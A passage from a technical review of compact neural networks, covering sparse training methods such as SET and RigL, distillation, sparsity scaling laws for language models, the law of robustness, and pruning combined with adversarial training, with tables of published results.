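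The learning rate explains much of the conflict with Frankle and Carbin. Liu and colleagues removed 80% of the weights of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and compared the two kinds of starting values:

| Initial learning rate | Original starting weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.1 | 91.8% | 91.7% |

The original weights help only at the lower learning rate, where both networks are less accurate than at the higher one. At the higher rate, large early steps may move the weights so far that their starting values no longer matter, which would also explain why warmup restores the benefit.

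Frankle and Carbin replied that new random weights work well enough until about 80% of the weights are removed, and that only more extreme pruning needs the original starting weights. Liu and colleagues found almost no difference between the two on VGG-16 with 95% removed (93.2% against 93.1% accuracy), but they pruned in a single round and without warmup. The two results are compatible, since the starting weights matter little except at extreme sparsity with a gentle learning rate.

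The evidence against the filter result is stronger. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet networks for only 20 epochs, usually at the lowest learning rate of the original training. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports that with 90 epochs and a better learning rate schedule, filter-pruned networks beat those trained from scratch. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also found fine-tuning generally better, especially on ImageNet. But 90 epochs is as long as Liu and colleagues' full ImageNet training run, and it comes on top of training the large network. For someone who already has the large network, pruning it and fine-tuning for a long time is probably better. Someone who doesn't can get close by training the small network directly, if its shape is known.

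### Sparse from start to finish

Dynamic sparse training avoids the large network by keeping most weights at zero throughout training while changing which weights are zero. Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity*, called their version sparse evolutionary training (SET). It starts with connections at random positions. After each epoch, it removes the 30% of weights closest to zero and adds the same number of new connections at random. At their setting for classifiers, a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about 41,000 connections, or 3.9% of the number in a dense layer, and SET replaces about 12,300 of them per epoch.

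On CIFAR-10, a SET network without convolutions reached 74.8% accuracy with about 0.3 million weights. Its dense counterpart was less accurate despite having around a hundred times as many weights. The twenty-layer diagonal-circulant network reached 56%, but the training setups differ too much for a direct comparison.

RigL, from Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, chooses the new connections with more care. Every 100 training steps, it does the following in each layer:

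1. Remove the weights with the smallest absolute values. The share is 30% at first and shrinks to zero about three quarters of the way through training.
2. Compute the gradient for every possible connection, including the missing ones.
3. Add the same number of connections where the gradient is largest, since changing those weights should reduce the loss fastest.
4. Start the new weights at zero, so that the network's output doesn't jump, and continue training.

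The full gradient is expensive, but at 90% sparsity, computing it once every 100 steps adds only about 3% to the training operations. Evci and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the dense network reaches 76.8%:

| Method | 80% sparse | 90% sparse | 95% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random positions | 70.6% | 65.8% | 59.5% |
| Smaller dense network | 72.1% | 68.9% | no figure |
| SET | 72.9% | 69.6% | 64.4% |
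| RigL | 74.6% | 72.0% | 67.5% |
| Gradual pruning | 75.6% | 73.9% | 70.6% |
| RigL, five times as long | 76.6% | 75.7% | 73.1% |

Gradual pruning starts with the dense network and removes weights during a single training run. The smaller dense network has about as many parameters as the sparse ones, a comparison that many experiments on structured matrices leave out. RigL beats this small dense network by 2.5 to 3 percentage points, so spreading the same number of weights over a wide network works better than packing them into a narrow one, but only if the connections can move during training. A sparse network with connections in fixed random positions does worse than the small dense one.

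Evci and colleagues also tested a kind of lottery ticket. They kept the connections that RigL had found at 80% sparsity, reset them to their original starting weights and trained without moving any of them. Accuracy was 70.8%, barely above the 70.6% for randomly placed connections. This may be partly because training with fixed connections gets stuck in poor solutions. Evci and colleagues found no low-loss path between such a solution and a pruned one using only the two networks' connections, but they found one when they allowed all connections.

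At equal training length, RigL is less accurate than gradual pruning but needs much less computation. At 90% sparsity, training with RigL for five times the usual length takes 52% of the operations of a normal dense run, about the same as gradual pruning at 51%. The resulting network is 1.8 points more accurate than the pruned one. At 80% sparsity, the same extended training takes 114% of the dense run's operations, while gradual pruning for one and a half times the usual length reaches almost the same accuracy with 84%. In a small language model that predicted text one character at a time, RigL didn't match pruning even with longer training.

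In a reproducibility report on *Rigging the Lottery*, Sundar and Dwaraknath (2021) came within 0.1% of RigL's published accuracy on CIFAR-10. Later ImageNet figures vary with the training recipe and how the weights are divided among layers. At 95% sparsity, *Beyond Masked Sparsity* (2026) reports 69.6%, and *SparseOpt* (2026) reports 72.3% after 90 epochs and 72.9% with a modified optimizer. *Advancing Weight and Channel Sparsification with Enhanced Saliency* (2025) reports gains over RigL of 1.1 points at 80% sparsity and 1.3 points at 90%.

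Most of these savings appear only in operation counts, because the software usually stores full-sized matrices and multiplies by the zeros. *Beyond Masked Sparsity* describes code that skips the zeros. When used in the last layer of ResNet-50, this code saved energy only at sparsities of 90% and above. *BARTER* (2026) removes whole channels and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that exchange information between positions) during training, so the matrices shrink. With about 90% of the channels and heads removed, accuracy was 0.9 points below RigL's on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 below on Tiny ImageNet.

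### Learning from a larger network's outputs

In distillation, a small network, called the student, learns to reproduce the probabilities that the large one, the teacher, gives to every possible answer. The student keeps none of the teacher's weights. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the correct label. For a photograph of a cat, for example, the teacher might give "dog" a much higher probability than "truck".

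A network turns its scores $z_i$ into probabilities proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the unlikely answers count for more. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) combines two losses, which can be written as

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\left(-\log q_{\text{correct}}\right) + \lambda\, T^2 \left(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)}\right).$$

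Here $p$ are the teacher's probabilities, $q$ are the student's, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the correct label and the teacher. The factor $T^2$ compensates for a higher temperature, which shrinks the gradients of the second term by about the same factor.

Suppose the teacher scores cat, dog and truck at 4, 2 and 0. Student A gives the same scores, while student B gives 4, 0 and 2, so it considers the truck more plausible than the dog. With $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$:

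| | Cat, dog, truck at $T = 2$ | Loss on the label | Loss against the teacher | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | | | |
| Student A | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.143 | 0.832 | 1.74 |
| Student B | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 0.143 | 0.987 | 2.05 |

Both students give the cat a probability of 0.867 at the normal temperature, so the label alone can't tell them apart. The comparison with the teacher can, and its gradient raises student B's score for the dog. Student A's loss against the teacher isn't zero because the teacher itself is uncertain, but no student can do better. (Other versions of this loss try to pass on robustness as well, and a later section covers them.)

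### Sparse language models at equal compute

Language models seem to tolerate sparsity less well than image classifiers. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) reports the perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of the smallest GPT-2 model. The dense model had a perplexity of 22.2, while the sparse models trained with RigL had 22.8 at 50% sparsity, 29.9 at 80% and 53.8 at 90%. But the sparse models have far fewer weights than the dense one, so these figures don't show whether a smaller dense model would have done better.

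Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, made a fairer comparison. They pruned language models gradually during training, and the best general schedule spent the first quarter of the compute on the dense model, half on pruning and the last quarter on the final sparse model. They then fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{A}{\bar N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $\bar N$ is the average number of weights over the whole of training. The other letters are fitted constants. With a fixed number of weights, this is the standard scaling law for dense models, known as the Chinchilla law.

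Suppose a model starts with 100 million weights and ends with 20 million. Late steps take a fifth as much compute as early ones, so about half of all steps take place at the final size, and the average number of weights over training is about 40 million. According to the law, the sparse model performs like a dense one with 40 million weights that trained on the same text with the same compute. The sparse model is therefore half the size of the dense one, but its loss is no lower for the same amount of training.

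A dense model with 20 million weights could train on twice as much text with the same compute. It would probably still be worse, because these runs already used more than ten times the compute-optimal amount of text.

In a larger test, Jin and colleagues pruned a model from 1.14 billion weights to half that number. Its loss was 2.44, compared with 2.46 for a dense model that had the same average size and ended with 1.34 times as many weights. Their average accuracies on reasoning and language tests were nearly equal, at 42.4% and 42.5%. However, the compute figures include only nonzero weights. The software also multiplied by the zeros, so the actual compute needed to reach 80% sparsity could be up to five times higher.

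Sparsity has a clearer advantage when text is scarce. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, trained 500 language models with a form of SET, repeating the same text up to 16 times. Their law estimates how much fresh text the repetition is worth. If $U$ is the amount of unique text and $R$ the number of repeats after the first pass, the effective amount is

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right).$$

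The constant $R^*$ is 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 at 50% sparsity. Sixteen passes over the same text therefore help a dense model about as much as 5.3 passes' worth of fresh text, and a 50% sparse model about as much as 7.1. Structured matrices similarly gave clear gains on small, repeated image datasets but not on fresh text.

When training data was repeated, moderately sparse models reached a lower loss than dense ones at equal compute, provided the compute budget was large enough. This held even when Wu and colleagues counted operations on zero weights toward the sparse models' compute. Loss was lowest at 45 to 50% sparsity.

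Their largest claimed saving is less certain. With 1.3 billion unique tokens, the law predicts that a sparse model with 0.68 billion nonzero weights can match the best dense model, which has 2.60 billion, for an eighth of the compute. The sparse model is 60% zeros, and counting them would reduce the saving to about threefold. The dense model also takes a lot of compute to reach its loss, because large amounts of compute bring only tiny improvements near its lowest possible loss. Wu and colleagues kept the training settings consistent across sizes instead of tuning each model, and they cite work showing that stronger regularization helps dense models on repeated text, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The predictions for 13 and 130 billion unique tokens go far beyond the data they trained on.

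### When a teacher pays for itself

Developers have used distillation to train several families of language models, including Gemma and Minitron. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find out when distillation is worthwhile. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. A better teacher improved the student up to a point, after which the student got worse because it could no longer imitate the teacher well enough to benefit.

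With enough data and compute, ordinary training reaches at least as low a loss as distillation. Distillation reaches the same loss faster if the student's training budget is below a threshold that grows with the student's size, and if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. Busbridge and colleagues recommend training a single small model directly when no teacher is available, because the compute needed to train a teacher is better used on the small model.

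## Does resisting adversarial inputs require more parameters?

A network large enough to classify clean images well can fail completely under adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues showed this with a small convolutional network for MNIST that had roughly 13,000 parameters, with 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers and 64 units in its dense layer. They repeatedly doubled these layer sizes and trained each version on clean digits, on one-step attacks, and on PGD attacks that could change every pixel value by up to 0.3.

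The small networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they gave the same answer for every input. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) estimate from the published curve that robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters. It reached about 95% at 3 million.

A network that gives the same answer for every image is right for about 10% of digits, and no attack can lower that figure, so this is a sensible solution for a network that can't do better. Doing better is hard because a simple boundary that separates two sets of points can still cut through the box of permitted changes around each point. The experiment doesn't show whether the small networks had no good robust solution or whether training failed to find one, and the difference matters for pruning.

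Size doesn't help much without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks trained on clean images resisted one-step attacks better. But *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) tested wider networks with the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack and found no real robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, includes a normally trained network with about 36 million parameters. That network has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% robust accuracy at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

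### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under certain assumptions, a small network can't both memorize noisy data and have a small Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network $f$ with $p$ parameters learns from $n$ random inputs $x_i$ in $d$ dimensions, with labels $y_i$ between −1 and 1. With high probability,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(f(x_i)-y_i\right)^2 \le \sigma^2 - \eta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge C\,\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

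where $C$ stands for a constant and some logarithmic factors. The result needs these assumptions:

- The labels contain noise. Their average variance for a given input, $\sigma^2$, is above zero.
- The network's training error is below the noise level by a margin $\eta$, so it has memorized some of the noise.
- The parameters have at most polynomial size in $n$ and $d$, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly.
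- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of not too many distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most inputs.
- The dimension $d$ is large compared with $\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2\sigma^2/\eta^2$. Without this condition, the bound is smaller by a factor of $\sigma$.

A sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions satisfies isoperimetry. The first coordinate of a point on it can be anything from −1 to 1, but at a random point it is typically only about 0.02 from zero. Formally, for some constant $c$ and every function with Lipschitz constant $L$,

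$$P\left(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are +1 or −1 at random and the network fits them exactly. The average value of any fixed function is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so by isoperimetry the function equals that label on a random input with probability at most about $e^{-d/(2cL^2)}$. About half of the inputs have that label, so the function fits all of them with probability at most about $e^{-nd/(4cL^2)}$.

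A network can choose among many functions, which improves its chances. With $N$ functions to choose from, the probability that at least one fits is at most $N$ times as large, or

$$e^{\log N - nd/(4cL^2)}.$$

A fit is therefore very unlikely unless $L$ is at least of the order $\sqrt{nd/\log N}$. This bound depends on the parameter count because $\log N = p\log k$ when each of $p$ parameters can take $k$ values. If the parameters are continuous, the smoothness assumption ensures that rounding them finely hardly changes the outputs. In a quantized network, $\log N$ is proportional to the number of stored bits.

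No bound of this general kind can be better by more than logarithmic factors. A function with a smooth bump of the right height at every training point fits the data. It takes $n(d+1)$ parameters, and the bumps need not be steep because random points in high dimensions lie far apart. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions first saves parameters but makes the function steeper, at the rate the law requires.

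### Numbers for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is 153.6 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for the networks trained on flattened images is:

| Network | Parameters $p$ | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal-circulant, 2 layers | 21,000 | 86 |
| Diagonal-circulant, 20 layers | 200,000 | 28 |
| Dense | 9.4 million | 4 |
| One parameter per training pixel value | 153.6 million | 1 |

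These figures show how the bound changes with size, but they don't predict the Lipschitz constant of any real network because they ignore large constants. With the explicit constants in Bubeck and Sellke's proof for finite classes, $c = 1$, and 32-bit parameters, the lower bound of 28 falls to at most 0.06. This adds no restriction, since any function that equals +1 at one point of the unit sphere and −1 at another has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

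The constant also depends on the scale of the inputs. The theory is meant for inputs of length about 1, while a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1 has a length of nearly 30. A constant of 28 in the theory's units is therefore only about 1 in pixel units. Images also vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. If the effective dimension were 30, the constant would fall from 28 to less than 3.

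Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the MNIST experiment but called the comparison highly speculative. For an effective dimension $d$ between 15 and 150, $nd$ is about 1 to 10 million, while the networks became robust at 0.2 to 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, they suggested that good robust networks might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, assuming an effective dimension of about a hundredth of the pixel count. But they also cited an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension. With 14 million images, that gives 560 million parameters, which is within the range of 100 million to a billion that robust ImageNet networks already had at the time.

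### Where the law applies

The law restricts only networks that memorize noise, so stopping training early can avoid the restriction. It doesn't explain why Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks collapsed, because those networks didn't fit their training data at all. It also doesn't clearly apply to the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, which has about 365 million parameters and trained on 300 million synthetic images. With these numbers, the formula gives a bound of 50, worse than for the small twenty-layer network above. But the large network trained on each image only once or twice on average, so it had little chance to memorize noise.

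Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites a result by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on two kinds of simplified model. Random-feature models, in which only the output layer learns, were not robust at any size, while models based on a linear approximation to network training became robust once $p$ reached about $nd$.

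The factor $d$ depends on isoperimetry. If all the images lay along a single curve, for example, the other dimensions would make no difference. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the isoperimetry assumption and requires only that the inputs lie within a bounded region. Its bound is of the order $\sqrt{n/p}$, so $p$ of the order $n$ may be enough. For CIFAR-10, that would be 50,000 parameters instead of 153.6 million.

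Wu and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how steep the function must be, of the order $n^{1/d}$, that holds for any number of parameters. More training points in the same space have to lie closer together, and a function that gives neighbouring points different labels has to be steep. At CIFAR-10's full dimension, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, so the bound is no real constraint. With an effective dimension of 10, $n^{1/d}$ would be about 3, but the bound multiplies it by a small constant.

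In *Does Order Matter*, More, Das and colleagues (2026) connected these bounds to robustness on new data. Suppose a network fits noisy training labels exactly, and an attacker can move each input by a distance $\rho$. The network's squared error is at most $(L\rho)^2$ on attacked training inputs, but at least $\sigma^2$ on new inputs, even without an attack. The gap between the two is at least $\sigma^2 - (L\rho)^2$. From this, they again derived a bound on $L$ of the order $n^{1/d}$. For functions with low robust loss, the bound also depends on $\rho$ and on how low that loss is. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, which they point out would enter only with a further assumption such as isoperimetry.

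The parameter requirement can still hold under a weaker assumption than isoperimetry. Peter extended Bubeck and Sellke's bound to inputs with heavier tails, such as independent values from a Laplace distribution. The full bound holds if $p$ times a logarithmic factor is at most about $61n$, or 3 million for CIFAR-10. Above that, the proven bound falls faster as $p$ grows, and for some distributions this weakening is unavoidable. The law is therefore better supported for small networks than for large ones.

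A further objection is that the Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because it depends on the scale of the scores and can be determined by one steep spot far from any real image. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead used the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. For classifiers that fit noisy data under isoperimetry, this distance is at most on the order of $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, the reciprocal of Bubeck and Sellke's bound. A large average distance again needs about $nd$ parameters, and this result doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The proof also covers quantized networks. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance grew with the width of the network.

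### What this means for structured networks

For a structured network, $p$ is the number of stored values. Bubeck and Sellke count a shared weight once, however many matrix entries use it, and the amount of sharing affects only a logarithmic term in their bound. A 1,024 × 1,024 circulant matrix therefore counts as 1,024 parameters.

In a sparse network, only the nonzero weights count as parameters, up to a logarithmic factor for the choice of their positions. Kumar, Luo and Sellke refined this count in 2024 by adding the information that the positions carry about the training data. Distillation doesn't avoid the law either, because a larger teacher improves the student's bound by at most a logarithmic factor.

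Depth might help, because the general bound for a network with $D$ layers is $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, which lowers the bound for the twenty-layer diagonal-circulant network from 28 to about 6. But this benefit nearly disappears if the product of the layers' spectral norms stays moderate, and keeping that product small is a common way to make networks robust.

Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved a bound that depends on the number of distinct hyperplanes along which the network's function bends, not on the number of stored values. It covers networks with one hidden layer, ReLU or other piecewise-linear activations, and weights of any size. Each ReLU unit bends the function along one hyperplane. If a network has $k$ distinct hyperplanes and fits $n$ noisy data points, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order $\sqrt{n/(k+1)}$, up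 to a logarithmic factor.

A circulant hidden layer can have as many distinct hyperplanes as a dense one. With 3,072 units, Shmalo's bound on CIFAR-10 is about 4 for both. A network with one diagonal-circulant hidden layer of this width and a single output has 12,288 parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke's formula gives it a bound of 112. Both bounds hold when the weights are of moderate size, so the larger one is the one that matters. When the weights are unlimited, only Shmalo's bound applies, and weight sharing does not increase it.

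A compact network can still resist adversarial inputs. The theory rules out only a smooth network that memorizes noise with few parameters. A compact network that doesn't memorize noise can have a small Lipschitz constant, and having few parameters makes noise harder to memorize.

### How robust accuracy grows with size, data and compute

Measurements answer this question more clearly than theory does. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) was an early attempt to fit scaling laws for adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues then fitted such laws on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained eight residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from several generators. One of their formulas has the form of the Chinchilla law, $L =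 A/N^\alpha + B/D^\beta + E$, where $L$ is a loss that combines clean and attacked images, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training images instead of tokens. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the images.

With good synthetic images, the best use of extra compute is to increase model size and data at about the same rate, but with the worst images, most of it is better used on a larger model.

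Previous record networks were too large for the amount of data they trained on. With the same training compute as the 267-million-parameter record holder, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network that was about one percentage point more robust. Their formula also predicts that a network of half the best size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more compute, if it trains on more images. But the formula's term $A/N^\alpha$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, grows as the network shrinks, so below some size no amount of data can bring the loss down to the same level.

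The fitted scaling laws also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network got wrong. Based on these attempts, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed their original class. They estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at about 90%. Training a network to reach that level would take around $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their largest training run.

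RobustBench's newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models at the 8/255 budget, published from 2018 to 2024. The table shows some of the entries. In "WideResNet-94-16", the first number is the depth and the second is the width relative to a standard residual network.

| Network | Year | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
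| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 365 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 2024 | 79 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 267 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2024 | 36 million | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2021 | 267 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2021 | 36 million | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 2021 | 11 million | 87.35% | 58.50% |
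| WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 2018 | 46 million | 87.14% | 44.04% |

The three networks from 2021 give the best evidence on size because *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* trained them all with 100 million synthetic images. Going from 11 to 267 million parameters raised robust accuracy by 7.6 percentage points but clean accuracy by only 1.4.

Training matters more than size over this range. The 11-million-parameter network is 14 points more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network, which is four times as large. The best 36-million-parameter network has a tenth as many parameters as the record holder and is 6 points less robust. The record holder is 15 points more robust than the best PreActResNet-18, but some of that gap comes from three years of better training methods.

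Larger pretrained vision models were also more robust in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), where the average attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But the tests used random changes, masks and common image corruptions instead of PGD, and the models differed in more than size. Models may also be able to gain robustness without more parameters. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports large gains for vision-language models that do more computation per answer, provided their training has prepared them to use it. Most of the models tested were small.

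These measurements offer little guidance on very compact networks, because the smallest network in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments has 6 million parameters, 30 times as many as the twenty-layer diagonal-circulant network. Mądry and colleagues got high robust accuracy with about 200,000 parameters, but on MNIST, which is much easier than CIFAR-10.

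## Can a network be pruned and stay robust?

The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image. If robust weights exist at that size but training fails to find them, it should be possible to train a large network and then prune it. Later experiments show that this works. With adversarial training, pruning can remove 90% of a network's weights while reducing robust accuracy by only a few percentage points. An older claim, that pruning makes an ordinary network robust without any adversarial training, has much weaker support.

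### Sparsity without adversarial training

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, trained ordinary networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained the rest. They tested the networks with four attacks. The fast gradient sign method and a version of it with a random start limit the $\ell_\infty$ size of the change to the input, while DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that alters the network's answer. Moderately sparse networks were more robust than dense ones, but at very high sparsity robustness fell sharply, sometimes before clean accuracy did.

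Part of this can be explained for a linear classifier with score $\sum_i w_i x_i$. An attacker who can change every pixel by $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Removing weights shrinks that sum, which helps as long as the margin doesn't shrink equally. If the attack is instead limited in $\ell_2$ norm, the largest shift depends on the length of $w$, and sparsity has no such advantage. In the linear experiments, sparsity made $\ell_2$ robustness slightly worse.

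Guo and colleagues proved that, for deep networks, an upper bound on the expected local Lipschitz constant falls as sparsity rises. But the guaranteed reduction comes only from the chance that the whole last hidden layer is inactive, which makes the output constant near that input. One of their MNIST networks has hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. If 90% of its weights are removed and half of the 300 units are active, each unit in the last hidden layer has about a one in seven million chance of losing all its weights from active units, and this would have to happen to all 100 units at once. The theorem therefore can't explain the measured gains. It also assumes that weights are removed at random, whereas pruning removes the smallest.

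The gains depend on the attack, too. Guo and colleagues also tested two heavily pruned MNIST networks from an earlier paper that two of them had co-written:

| Network | Accuracy under a one-step attack | Average $\ell_2$ change DeepFool needs |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, dense | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100, 98.2% pruned | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5, dense | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5, 99.1% pruned | 67.9% | 1.74 |

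After pruning, LeNet-300-100 looks more robust under one attack and less robust under the other.

None of the four attacks is the full PGD attack, and ordinary networks have almost no robustness to PGD for pruning to preserve. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained ordinary networks of five sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and accuracy under PGD was below 1% in every case.

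Guo and colleagues mention two other studies from the same year with opposite conclusions. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, may explain such conflicts. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) describes ten rounds of pruning and fine-tuning on a wide residual network. Without weight decay, measured robust accuracy fell by more than 25%. With it, robust accuracy rose by 3.5%, but the rise shrank to less than 0.4% when the attacks were corrected for known failures. The pruned network had trained for 100 extra epochs with weight decay, which weakened the attacks and accounted for most of the apparent benefit of pruning.

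Studies have repeatedly reported that pruning improves robustness. *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that removing filters or whole layers does so without reducing clean accuracy. Piras and colleagues object to one such study because it relied on a one-step attack. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that an 80% sparse network beat a dense one under both one-step and PGD attacks, at nearly every attack strength, on two image datasets with several visual styles. But the sparse network was also trained differently, so sparsity may not be the cause.

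### Pruning during adversarial training

Ye and colleagues combined pruning with adversarial training. An adversarially trained network has fewer weights near zero than an ordinary one, so simply deleting the small ones afterwards does more damage. Their method instead pushes the network towards sparsity while it trains, using an optimization technique called the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It keeps the trained weights $\theta$, a sparse copy $z$, and a running total $u$ of the differences between them, and repeats three steps:

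1. Generate PGD examples and update $\theta$ to reduce the loss on them plus a penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - z + u\|^2$, which pulls $\theta$ towards $z - u$.
2. Project onto the sparse weights: set $z$ to $\theta + u$, keep the largest entries up to the permitted number, and replace the others with zero.
3. Add $\theta - z$ to $u$.

Suppose a layer has the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and can keep only two. The sparse copy is (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0), and $u$ becomes (0, 0, 0.4, 0.1). The penalty now pulls the last two weights towards zero and beyond. If the fourth doesn't matter, it shrinks. If the third matters for resisting attacks, the adversarial loss holds it near 0.4. Its entry in $\theta + u$ is then about 0.8, which is larger than the second entry's absolute value of 0.5, so the next projection keeps the third weight and drops the second. A weight that starts out small can therefore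 survive pruning if it is useful.

The MNIST experiments used the same kind of small convolutional network that had collapsed for Mądry and colleagues. Size 1 is the smallest of those networks, and size 4 is four times as wide. Ye and colleagues removed whole filters, so the pruned networks are ordinary narrow ones. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3:

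| Final size | From scratch | Cut from size 4 | Cut from size 8 | Cut from size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 96.22 / 89.41 | 97.31 / 92.16 | 96.19 / 87.79 |
| 2 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 97.68 / 91.77 | 98.31 / 93.93 | 98.07 / 89.95 |
| 4 | 98.15 / 91.38 | | 98.87 / 94.27 | 98.87 / 94.77 |

The 11.35% accuracy almost certainly comes from a network that answers "1" for every image, since 1,135 of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set are ones. Such a network scores the same with or without an attack. Ye and colleagues describe this outcome as a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum. They tried seven ways of setting the starting weights and several optimizers, with ten random seeds each. Only two combinations escaped the saddle point, and their accuracy was still much lower than the pruned network's.

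Robust weights for the size-1 network therefore exist, but adversarial training from scratch rarely finds anything close to them. Starting from a larger network doesn't always work either. Pruning the size-2 network to size 1 again gave 11.35% accuracy, because the size-2 network had also collapsed. Reusing the larger network's starting weights without pruning, as the lottery ticket hypothesis suggests, also failed at size 1 in every case.

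On CIFAR-10 the advantage is much smaller wherever the small network can be trained at all. In this table each pruned network comes from one twice as wide, and a ResNet of size 16 would be the standard ResNet-18:

| Size | LeNet, from scratch | LeNet, pruned | ResNet, from scratch | ResNet, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 / 10.00 | 50.30 / 31.33 | 57.16 / 34.40 | 64.53 / 37.90 |
| 2 | 55.03 / 33.29 | 62.77 / 34.52 | 71.16 / 42.45 | 73.21 / 43.14 |
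| 4 | 65.01 / 36.30 | 70.50 / 37.92 | 77.35 / 44.99 | 78.12 / 45.49 |
| 8 | 72.80 / 37.67 | 71.93 / 39.00 | 77.26 / 47.28 | 81.83 / 48.00 |

The smallest LeNet collapses again, to exactly 10%, which is the score for giving the same answer to every image when ten classes are equal in size. In the other rows, pruning adds between 0.5 and 3.5 points of robust accuracy. To make the comparison fairer, Ye and colleagues doubled the training time of small networks whose loss was still falling. But they used loss on the test images to choose which version of each network to report, so all the figures are slightly too high.

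On larger CIFAR-10 networks, removing single weights preserved clean and robust accuracy best. Column pruning, which removes the weights at the same position in every filter of a layer, came second, and removing whole filters was worst. This order is expected, since each pattern restricts the choice of which weights to remove more than the one before it.

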